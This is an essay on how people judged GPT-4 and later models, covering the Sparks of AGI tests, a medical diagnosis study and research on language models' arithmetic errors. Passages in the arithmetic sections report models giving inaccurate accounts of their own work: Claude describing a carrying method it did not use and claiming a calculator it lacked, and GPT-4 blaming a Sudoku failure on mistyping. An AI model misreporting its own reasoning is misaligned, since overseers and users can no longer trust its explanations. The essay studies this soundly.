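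Comparing a model's exam marks with people's also requires deciding which people to use. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* describes a re-analysis by Martinez, a researcher at MIT, who found that the comparison group may have consisted of people who had already failed at least once. Martinez told the New York State Bar Association that GPT-4 struggled particularly with the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the other questions.

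By 2026 the best models were beating the best students on some very hard exams. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* reports that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the top human score in natural sciences at Tokyo by 503 to 453, but got only 25% on world history essays.

### What Gates was in a position to judge

Several people judged the model that evening, and their judgments deserve different amounts of trust. Marking multiple-choice answers takes no expertise, so it matters little that someone from OpenAI did it. The open questions needed an expert, and Gates is not a biologist, so his description of those answers as "outstanding" carries weight because of the outside grader's marks. Gates does not name the grader in his essay, or say whether the grader knew a machine had written the answers. The reply about the sick child had no marking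 scheme, and the people who praised it had just watched the model get 59 out of 60, which may well have made them generous.

Gates was better qualified to judge what GPT-4 might be good for. He had spent decades in software, and on the strength of the demonstration he predicted that AI would change how people work, learn and get health care. This prediction went far beyond what a biology exam can show and depended on his sense of how quickly software improves. He knew that GPT-4 had serious faults. His essay mentions wrong answers to maths problems and advice to stay at hotels that don't exist, and he expected developers to have largely fixed these faults in less than two years. On the podcast he describes the model failing at Sudoku and then responding that it must have mistyped.

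His change of mind was also narrower than the word "stunning" suggests. In the same essay he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought us substantially closer to "strong AI", meaning systems that can do everything a human brain can. He thought the danger of AI running out of control was no more urgent than before. By August 2026 he was more alarmed. In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he warned that AI was a grave threat to jobs and human life, and said that dealing with the risks should be "the world's top priority".

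## Microsoft researchers' months with GPT-4 before its release

Some researchers at Microsoft had GPT-4 for months before its public release in March 2023, while Gates and his guests questioned it for one evening. The researchers could invent questions, vary them and come back the next day with harder ones, so their impressions should have been much more reliable. But the public learned of these trials mostly through a selection of striking answers, which came from a version of the model that was never released.

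### The people who had access

In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life, the reporter David Kestenbaum describes a secret demonstration of GPT-4 at Microsoft's headquarters in September 2022. The audience included Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, who was uneasy about how much Microsoft was spending on language models. GPT-4 was first given an AP Biology question. It picked the right answer and explained it, and Lee noticed that it kept using the word "because", correctly each time. He remained "super skeptical", since he saw a language model as a "correlation machine" that could not possibly understand cause and effect.

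A limited number of employees then got access after signing confidentiality agreements. They could not discuss the model with anyone who lacked access, so a small group met every Friday to swap experiences. The meetings probably helped them think of better tests, but the secrecy meant that for months few outsiders could challenge their interpretations of the answers.

Both companies asked Lee to find out how such models might affect healthcare and medical research. Lee recalls in *First Contact*, a chapter of *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, that he used the model, then code-named Davinci3, every day for more than six months and held thousands of chat sessions with it. He wrote the book with Carey Goldberg, a journalist, and Isaac Kohane, a physician who hoped for a partnership between people and machines that he called "symbiotic medicine".

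Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, chaired Aether, the company's committee on responsible AI. Its leaders and engineers got early access to GPT-4 to look for problems. In *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, Horvitz (2023) recalls that while the wider team examined safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness, he tried the model on hard problems in medicine, education and the sciences. He later invited twenty outside experts to try it and write essays about it.

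Sébastien Bubeck, who ran Microsoft's research group on the foundations of machine learning, led the broadest published trial. In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks in fields from mathematics to law without special prompting. They thought people could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. Lee and Horvitz are among the paper's fourteen authors, so their accounts don't independently confirm its findings.

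### Why Bubeck's team invented its own tasks

The team began with what Bubeck thinks anyone would have tried, such as solving mathematical puzzles and analyzing poems. In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), recorded the month GPT-4 came out, he recalls that after each good answer they wondered whether something similar was already on the internet.

Benchmarks had the same problem. Bubeck's team did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so it could not tell which benchmark questions the data included. The files of BIG-bench, a large benchmark from Google, contained a code meant to help check for this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the training data included the whole benchmark. The code only proves that some text containing it was in the data, but that is reason enough to distrust GPT-4's BIG-bench score.

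Bubeck also thought that tests for people rest on hidden assumptions. GPT-4 outscored every human user on the Amazon questions on a website that offers practice interviews for software jobs, but he called it misleading to say that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that candidates will remember their work from one day to the next, so they never check, and GPT-4 began every session with no memory of the last one.

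Many of the abilities that interested Bubeck have no single correct answer. If a benchmark asks for a film review and the model's is very different from the stored human one, the model's could be better or worse. Bubeck also points out that a search engine can answer hard questions, yet nobody calls it intelligent. He gave more weight to whether GPT-4 could explain, check and discuss an answer.

The researchers invented tasks that were unlikely to be in the training data, then varied them or asked follow-up questions to see whether the model could cope. For example, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, then running on an older model, proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and put the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop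 and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

Giving both models the same question was a useful control, because it showed that a fluent model can still get it wrong. The answer was harder to judge because there was no scoring rule, so the verdict depended on which sentence a reader gave more weight. Bubeck called it "absolutely the right answer". Hofstadter was also stunned by a very similar plan, but he gave more weight to the senseless remark about the nail that came with it.

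### The unicorn drawing

Bubeck thought of the team's best-known test in the middle of the night. The model he had could only produce text, but that included computer code that describes pictures. Bubeck chose TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers, and asked for a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them. He then compiled the model's code into an image.

The picture had an oval body, four rectangles for legs and small squares for hooves. It also had a mane and an oval head with a tiny yellow triangle on top. Kestenbaum, who saw it later, thought it was a poor drawing but clearly a unicorn.

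Such a crude drawing is interesting because TikZ places each shape by its coordinates. Suppose one line of code draws a round head centred 3 units across and 2 units up, with a radius of half a unit. The horn then has to start about 2.5 units up. A horn with coordinates copied from another drawing would probably float in the air or stick out of the belly. GPT-4 also had to keep the parts consistent without seeing the picture.

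Bubeck was fairly sure that GPT-4 had not copied the whole drawing, because he could not imagine anyone drawing a unicorn in a mathematical language. His colleague Ece Kamar did not accept this guess about what people put online, and assumed that the model had memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere.

To test this, the researchers changed the drawing. They deleted the horn from the code and turned the unicorn to face the other way. Then they gave the edited code to GPT-4 in a new session, where it had no access to the earlier conversation, told it that this was a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add one. GPT-4 put the horn on the head. If it had merely recalled a memorised drawing, it would have put the horn where the head used to be, which was now the wrong end of the animal. It must have worked out where the head was from the edited code. (Any labels left in the code, such as a comment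 marking the head, would have made this much easier.)

Bubeck contrasted GPT-4 with earlier image-recognition programs. A change to a photograph too small for a person to see could make such a program mistake a cat for something else, and researchers took this to mean that the program had no real concept of a cat. GPT-4 had handled a change to its drawing of a unicorn. But this was a much milder test, because it involved only a few edits to one drawing, while researchers had deliberately searched for the changes that fooled the earlier programs.

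Even so, this result deserves more weight than most single successes, because neither luck nor memory explains it well. It shows that GPT-4 could find the parts of a simple figure in code and add to them sensibly. Bubeck's conclusion that it "really understands what is a unicorn" goes further, because people also know that unicorns are imaginary and that children like them, and the drawing didn't test that knowledge.

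### How the researchers changed their minds

A question about what other people believe affected Lee most. In it, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-4 had to say where each would think the cat was when they returned. It correctly answered that John would think the cat was in the basket, and Mark that it was in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and basket would think nothing because they are not sentient.

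This puzzle is a weaker test than the unicorn because it breaks the team's own rule. Kestenbaum notes that the puzzle is fairly famous, so versions of it were very likely in the training data. ChatGPT had struggled with such questions, which suggests GPT-4 didn't simply copy an answer, but GPT-4 had probably learned from more text than ChatGPT had. The joke about the box and basket made the answer more impressive but added little evidence that GPT-4 understood John.

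Lee told This American Life that the model gave him joy, disturbed him and made him lose sleep. He still would not say that it truly understood anything, but he began to wonder whether a large part of human intelligence is simpler and less special than we think. In his own chapter, Lee insists he is "no hype-monger", but suggests that systems like GPT-4 may be the most important technological advance of his lifetime. He also writes that using it is about "nurturing a relationship", and recalls being scolded by it. Such reactions are a reason to have someone less involved mark the model's answers.

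Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the team, thought that language models bluffed, and he expected that a better model would only take a little longer to expose. His wife, a psychologist, had once bluffed in the same way. For fun, she told a mathematics professor that his research was "basically looking at the Johnson graph", a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be right, and the professor took her for a mathematician.

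One way to test this view is to keep talking to the model. Eldan discussed advanced mathematics with GPT-4 over many days, felt that he was "running out of ammo" and eventually gave up. He first called the model an intellectual being by his own standards, but later said that perhaps he didn't want to call it intelligent, only capable of what an intelligent person can do. His experience is decent evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on a bluff that would fail in a longer conversation, and a single evening could not have provided that evidence. But an expert who talks to a model for days also supplies many of the ideas and corrections, so it is hard to know how much of the mathematics came from GPT-4.

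Horvitz wrote that GPT-4 left him "awestruck". He felt that its improvement over GPT-3.5 was like a "phase transition", the physicist's term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. But he was comparing two finished models, and one would need to measure several models in between to find out whether ability jumps at some point or climbs steadily.

### What Bubeck thought the method could not do

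Bubeck was more cautious about his method than the unicorn story suggests. On the Microsoft Research podcast he admitted that intelligence is very hard to define and that "we recognize it when we see it". He called GPT-4 AGI only in a "lowercase" sense, because it had no memory between sessions and nobody could easily teach it new concepts. He said it could not plan ahead, which made it very uneven in mathematics. He also said it invented facts. When his team asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, for example, GPT-4 gave the wrong gate.

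He also thought that testing GPT-4 could not explain where its abilities came from. He said nobody would work out why water freezes by watching a waterfall in summer and again in winter. A physicist would take pure water into a laboratory and change one thing at a time. For language models, this means training small networks on data the researchers have chosen.

Bubeck describes two networks, one trained only on systems of equations with three variables and the other on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. The first can solve new systems with three variables but fails with four or five. The second can solve those too, although Wikipedia seems to have little to do with the task. The researchers know that the networks differed only in their training data, so they can attribute the result to that data, which nobody at Microsoft could do with GPT-4.

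In the same interview he named a result that would be more conclusive than any drawing, a proof of a theorem that people do not know how to prove. Models could not produce such a proof in March 2023.

### Tests that outsiders could not repeat

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* drew criticism as soon as it came out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". He objected that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so outsiders could not seriously test the paper's main claim and had to take it on faith. He argued that nobody would read on if an unknown crank asked for scientific credit based on a program's output while keeping the program secret.

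The secrecy also limited Bubeck's team, which had to guess what was online. But Marcus's conclusion is too strong. Anyone with access to the released GPT-4 could write new puzzles or remove the horn from a new drawing, and a success on a good new test is informative even if the training data is secret. Marcus had an answer from Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 on nonsense questions the year before. Davis told him that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a new test might be reliable only the first time it was used, and the published puzzle about the eggs was of little further use.

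Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version. In a conversation about the diabetes drug metformin in Lee's chapter, the early model made something up, and the released GPT-4 gave a very different response to the same question. Lee and his coauthors print the two versions' answers in different typefaces. If a reader tried one of the published prompts in April 2023 and got a worse answer, OpenAI might have changed the model, the answer might have varied by chance, or the researchers might have published an unusually good one.

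The last possibility is hard to assess without knowing how many tasks the team tried and how often GPT-4 failed at each one. Bubeck and colleagues say they put special emphasis on finding GPT-4's limitations, and they reported many mistakes. This makes it less likely that they hid failures, but readers still cannot work out a success rate from a list of successes and a list of failures.

Some critics were more troubled by the paper's conclusion than by its tests. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but then makes over-the-top claims, according to the university's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), which summarises a Wired article. Ringer worried that calling such systems highly intelligent encourages people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed. Marcus asked whether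 a calculator or Siri might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. One of his readers replied that AGI had never meant freedom from error, and that GPT-4 fell somewhere within the human range on most subjects. They were partly arguing about what "AGI" should mean, which the egg and unicorn demonstrations could not settle.

The researchers also had a conflict of interest. Microsoft, their employer, had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, and *The AI Revolution in Medicine* has a foreword by Altman and praise from Gates on its cover. By June 2025, Bubeck was a research lead at OpenAI, according to a Microsoft Research podcast. None of this shows that the drawings were misleading. Lee had at first worried that Microsoft was wasting its money, and Eldan had expected to expose a bluff. But when the same people choose the tasks, judge the answers and decide which ones to publish, readers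 have to rely heavily on their judgment.

### A measured comparison in medicine

Lee predicted that models like GPT-4 would affect medicine in almost every imaginable way. His thousands of sessions gave him a sense of the model's strengths and its "alarmingly absurd blunders", but he could not learn from them how often it would reach the right diagnosis, or how often a doctor would. A later Microsoft project tried to measure both. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe its original version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Four of them, including Horvitz, had also worked on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

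They took 304 consecutive cases from a New England Journal of Medicine series that doctors find very hard. For each case, the doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full file and reveals only what the doctor or AI system requests.

That arrangement could easily have leaked clues to the diagnosis. In early trials, the model with the file replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, which hinted that the test would not help. Nori and colleagues had the model invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. To check for contamination, the team set aside the 56 newest cases, many of which were published after the models'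 training data ended.

Another model marked the diagnoses on a five-point scale that physicians had written. A diagnosis counted as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one. Physicians marked 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the model on five, mostly because the model had been too strict.

In this first version, British and American doctors with a median of 12 years' experience got 20% of the cases right, while GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got 49.3%. This gives some support to Lee's early enthusiasm, but even this later model got about half of these hard cases wrong.

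Microsoft published an expanded study in Science on 22 October 2026, announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 hard cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more ordinary cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

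Elicitation also affects how much ability people show, and the conditions for the doctors mattered a lot. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) also reports 22% accuracy for doctors who worked on the hard cases without reference materials. The "4 times" comes from comparing the system with these doctors. The system was about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up, and about 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases.

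The study could also separate the contributions of the system's parts, which is very hard to do from chat sessions. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, basic prompt. The simulated panel therefore added only about four percentage points, or some 13 cases, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model. The panel did cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000, from about $8,400. It made no significant difference on the emergency cases, but it raised the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

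In 2023, an experienced AI researcher told Kestenbaum that predicting the next word could improve models only up to a point, perhaps not much beyond GPT-4. Scores on the hard cases have since risen from 49.3% with GPT-4o to 78.9% with GPT-5. But by the time of GPT-5, developers had added a great deal of training on long reasoning, so the researcher may have been right about the limits of next-word prediction alone.

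The measured comparison also has limits. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, and Microsoft tested neither. Later models may have been trained on the "newest" cases of the 2025 version. Microsoft again tested its own system, but it plans to share the benchmark so that other researchers can run the same cases and count the failures. It is also preparing a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

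## Arithmetic errors in models that solve hard problems

In his chapter on testing GPT-4 before its release, Lee writes that it could solve a complex mathematics problem and then fail at "the simplest arithmetic". He thought it was both smarter and dumber than any person. He expected this to be one of the biggest difficulties in using such models, especially in medicine.

Bubeck's team found the same problem in GPT-4. When they gave it the expression 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 120. When it showed its steps, it wrote 28 + 64 = 92, which is correct. The first answer was 28 too high, so the model may have added 7 × 4 twice, but one example isn't enough to establish the cause. GPT-4 could do both multiplications, and do them before adding, but it still got the wrong answer when it answered immediately.

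Such mistakes were common. In GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, GPT-4 without help got 77 of 153 bare calculations wrong. The calculations involved whole numbers, decimals and mathematical functions. The group wrote some of its problems to find the limits of what a model could handle, so an ordinary user would not have seen the same error rate.

### How a model gets a sum wrong

One cause is the way a program cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the program cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The model received the first number as 830, 208 and 0, and the second as 352, 945 and 6. With the carry, the first groups add up to 1183, but the first group of the answer holds only three digits, 118. The 3 starts the next group, so the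 groups in the answer don't line up with the groups in the question.

If someone types the numbers with commas, the groups are 8, 302 and 080, and 3, 529 and 456. Each group in the answer (11, 831, 536) is then the sum of the matching groups in the two numbers. With commas, GPT-4's accuracy on 90 such problems rose from 84.4% to 98.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well, which suggests that commas didn't help merely because they are familiar. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, which gave the model more tokens to process without changing the groups, did not produce the same gain.

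GPT-3.5 got about 8% of addition problems right when the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either number being added. Almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, which is where the digit groups become misaligned. A model that was guessing or recalling similar sums would be unlikely to make such regular errors.

The other cause is the order of writing. People add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it. A model that answers at once has to write the leftmost digit first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, illustrate the difficulty with 147 + 255:

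1. The hundreds digits, 1 and 2, add up to 3, so the answer starts with 3 unless the tens column sends a carry.
2. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9. This is one short of a carry, so the units decide.
3. The units digits, 7 and 5, add up to 12. This carries 1 into the tens, which become 10 and carry 1 into the hundreds.
4. The answer is therefore 402, and its first digit depends on the last column.

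When the tens digits add up to 9, looking only one column ahead isn't enough to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. It is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 and 9 make 13 and there is a carry whatever the units are. Baeumel and colleagues tested two small open models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on five sets of 100 sums. Both models usually got the first digit right when looking one column ahead was enough to determine it, but struggled in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9.

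Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that a model with this habit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they assume that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. If the digits are random, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, and the prediction falls to 95%. The measurements fit that figure about as well, so the five special sets are better evidence.

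With more numbers to add, the carry can take more values and a model has more chances to misjudge it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. They argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the last two columns come to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. If they came to 1.98 hundreds, a slight overestimate would turn the carry into 2 and make the next digit one too high. The errors did cluster near such thresholds. Simple programs trained to read the model's internal activity could often recover the right digit even when the model wrote the wrong one.

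Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5's accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum needed, which seems to contradict this. The two results may be compatible, because a model that writes three digits at once can handle most carries within a group. After Singh and Strouse set aside the misaligned sums, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a group, where a carry from the next group would arrive.

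Multiplication is less well understood. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the rounding explanation on products and found that it fitted worse than a constant error rate. The model they studied most, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% of 16,991 products right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity 93% of the time. Because such answers look plausible, they are more dangerous in a medical calculation than absurd ones.

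### Why written working and calculators help

Writing out the working solves the problem of order. If a model first writes that 7 + 5 is 12, then that 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, then that 1 + 2 + 1 is 4, all the carries are already in the text when it starts to write 402. Writing out the working also breaks a large calculation into pieces that the model can do reliably. An informal trial, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), taught GPT-4 this method with a prompt that split 23 × 45 into 20 × 40, 3 × 40, 20 × 5 and 3 × 5, then added the results one at a time.

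A model can have this ability without using it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplications in which only a minority of the examples, such as a quarter or a tenth, included the intermediate steps. The models were therefore most likely to give a bare answer, and they got almost nothing right when the researchers always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled at random instead, accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of examples with steps, which suggests that the models succeeded whenever they happened to write the steps out. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to rewarded answers, the models' answers grew longer and accuracy rose to 100%. Someone who had tried these models before reinforcement learning would have concluded that they could not multiply.

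Calculators and code help in a different way, by doing the arithmetic so that the model only has to specify the calculation. In GitHub Next's set-up, GPT-4 wrote a short piece of code, an ordinary program ran it, and GPT-4 used the result in its answer. GitHub Next reports dramatic improvements, except on questions about dates, where the gain was marginal. These tools can't correct a calculation that the model has set up wrongly.

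Some researchers, including several members of Bubeck's team, have instead changed how numbers are represented. In a later paper, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model with only 100 million connections to multiply 12-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out intermediate steps. With the usual training, a model like this would fail at four digits. So these errors aren't inevitable in a language model, even one that answers at once.

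### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 internally. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains the main finding in plain language, and a longer account on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the details. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that stood for something recognisable, such as "ends in 9", and traced which patterns strengthened which others.

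The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One was approximate and combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together the paths gave 95. The model had apparently memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but it did not work from right to left and carry.

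The last-digit pattern also appeared in texts with no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the pattern for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was calculating with the pattern. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised the citation.

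When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation internally.

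So asking a model how it got a sum wrong is a poor way to find out. Working written before the answer is different, because the model uses it to produce the answer, but it can also mislead. When the same model had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation.

The study covers one small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different description of three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add by rotating them. The models may add differently, or the two groups may be describing similar processes in different terms.

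### A trial of GPT-4 with calculation tools

If GPT-4 was bad only at calculating, it should have had few weaknesses once it could use a calculator. Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested roughly this between June and August 2023 in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023). Wolfram Alpha is an online service that does calculations and looks up data, and Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run programs. Davis had tried nonsense questions on GPT-3 the year before, and Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI during the tests.

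Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new problems before trying any of them, started a new chat for nearly every problem and published all the answers. They were much more careful than most people who give informal demonstrations, but still called their collection small and haphazard and their scores "meaningless in themselves". Davis wrote 32 tedious numerical problems that need mostly elementary science, and 53 that need no calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 that he thought people might actually wonder about. In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024).

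| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's numerical problems (32) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Problems without calculation (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Aaronson's numerical problems (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| Total (105) | 53.25 | 58 | 90 |

Even with the tools, GPT-4 got only about half the marks. Random guessing would have earned 22.6 of the 53 marks on the problems without calculation, so GPT-4's score on those problems is less impressive than it looks. Davis and Aaronson were confident that the tools had helped, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone, so the trial can't show by how much.

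Many of the failures came from how GPT-4 used the tools. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without help, and then gave up. In another problem, it received the right distance in metres but failed to convert it to the requested unit. In a compound interest problem, it did not use Code Interpreter and got the answer wrong. It once treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26. But Davis and Aaronson noted that GPT-4 did a fair amount of arithmetic without the tools and usually got it right, which they found remarkable.

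Davis and Aaronson judged GPT-4's overall level to be that of a middling undergraduate, but added that its strengths and weaknesses "do not align with a human student". It found the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible under a special kind of arithmetic, a problem that even strong students would find hard. Yet on eight questions about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse, it got only two right with one tool and three with the other. Davis and Aaronson thought anyone with a primary-school understanding of eclipses should be able to answer these questions.

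### Arithmetic in 2025 and 2026

Recent models add and multiply far better than earlier ones if they can work through the problem before answering. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on 500 problems of each kind, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. The table shows how often GPT-5 got the answer exactly right at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

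| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% |
| Mean of a short list | 33.2% | 73.8% |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% |
| Standard deviation of a short list | 3.8% | 34.4% |

The improvement takes a lot of text. GPT-5 wrote an average of 21 tokens per multiplication at the low setting and 8,749 at the high one. Other models gained less. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% on multiplication, even with a large allowance for reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the companies' models had used tools despite the ban, so they treat these scores as upper limits. The limits apply only to those 2025 models, and newer ones have probably improved.

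Most people never encounter these conditions, because the system they use can run code. In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues wrote that commercial models had become better at arithmetic and often used tools for larger calculations, but could still make mistakes. The small models in their tests, which had to answer immediately, got between 25% and 61% of products right. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits and 2.6% when both had three. It is therefore still easy to find a language model that can't multiply, but its failures are weak evidence about the best models.

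### What experts concluded from the errors

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, the computer scientist Arkoudas (2023) drew the harshest conclusion, that GPT-4 did not reason at all. He gave it 21 problems, most of them newly invented, and reported that it solved none. He allowed that people make careless mistakes too, but argued that a person who made mistakes like GPT-4's, and repeated them when questioned, would clearly lack basic logical concepts. If such a person also gave many excellent answers, Arkoudas would suspect memorisation or cheating.

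This argument fails for arithmetic. GPT-4 reached 92 as soon as it wrote out the steps, so its answer of 120 did not show that it lacked the concepts. GPT-5 is a clearer case, because if wrong products showed that a model couldn't reason, GPT-5 would gain or lose that ability whenever someone changed a setting. But Arkoudas relied mainly on GPT-4's explanations and attempted proofs, which he found deeply flawed. GPT-4 had written out its working in those cases and still got it wrong, so better arithmetic doesn't rebut his argument.

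He also limited his claim to GPT-4 and said only testing could settle the matter for other models. He thought it implausible, though not impossible, that a system built on a language model would reason as well as an average trained engineer. Bolton and colleagues note that by October 2026, AI had settled some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. These results are very strong evidence against extending his verdict to later models.

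A more sympathetic explanation was that GPT-4 could reason but had no room to do its working. If so, errors should become rarer when a model has more room, and the results for GPT-5 strongly support this. But lack of room isn't the whole explanation. Commas improved GPT-4's addition without any extra working, and GPT-5 at its high setting wrote nearly 20,000 tokens for each standard deviation and still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong.

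*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) was more pessimistic about the same weakness, suggesting that the design of GPT models might fundamentally limit how many steps of complex reasoning they could coordinate. In one of its examples, a school problem about common factors, ChatGPT chose a sound method and wrote a correct first equation, then made a false assumption about the next step. Such a limit may exist, but the performance of reasoning models soon showed that it was much further off than these early mistakes suggested.

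The third conclusion, which Lee, Davis and Aaronson all shared, was that no single human level describes such a model. It has held up best, because the models' abilities stayed uneven after their arithmetic improved. In 2024 Davis compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. But when the astronaut in the eclipse questions was on the far side of the moon, o1-preview gave the same answers as for the near side, even though the Earth is not visible from the far side. The problems had been online for a year, so the model may have been trained on them, which makes its high score slightly less reliable and its failures more significant.

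A rough grade can still be a useful summary of many answers, but it is misleading when someone uses it to predict the next answer or bases it on a single arithmetic error. Later experiments measured this tendency to judge a model's general level from one error.

### The simple tasks that experts use now

Arithmetic has become less useful as a trick question for chatbots. A right answer to a multiplication problem may have come from a calculator, and a wrong one may only mean that the model was on a fast setting. Experts who want to show that a capable model lacks something basic now tend to choose other tasks.

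*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, concludes that models still can't count reliably. It also cites a 2024 finding that models can get the first digit of a product right but fail to give the last. This seems backwards to people, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first may depend on all their digits.

Most of the other examples involve space and physical objects. In Davis's trial, most of o1-preview's mistakes involved geometry or picturing a situation, such as a satellite passing over a turning Earth. The blunders that revived Hofstadter's doubts in 2026 were also spatial, and concerned stacking objects. A calculator would not have prevented these errors, so they are harder to dismiss than a wrong sum. But the arithmetic errors once looked just as basic, and many of them disappeared when the models wrote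 out their working.

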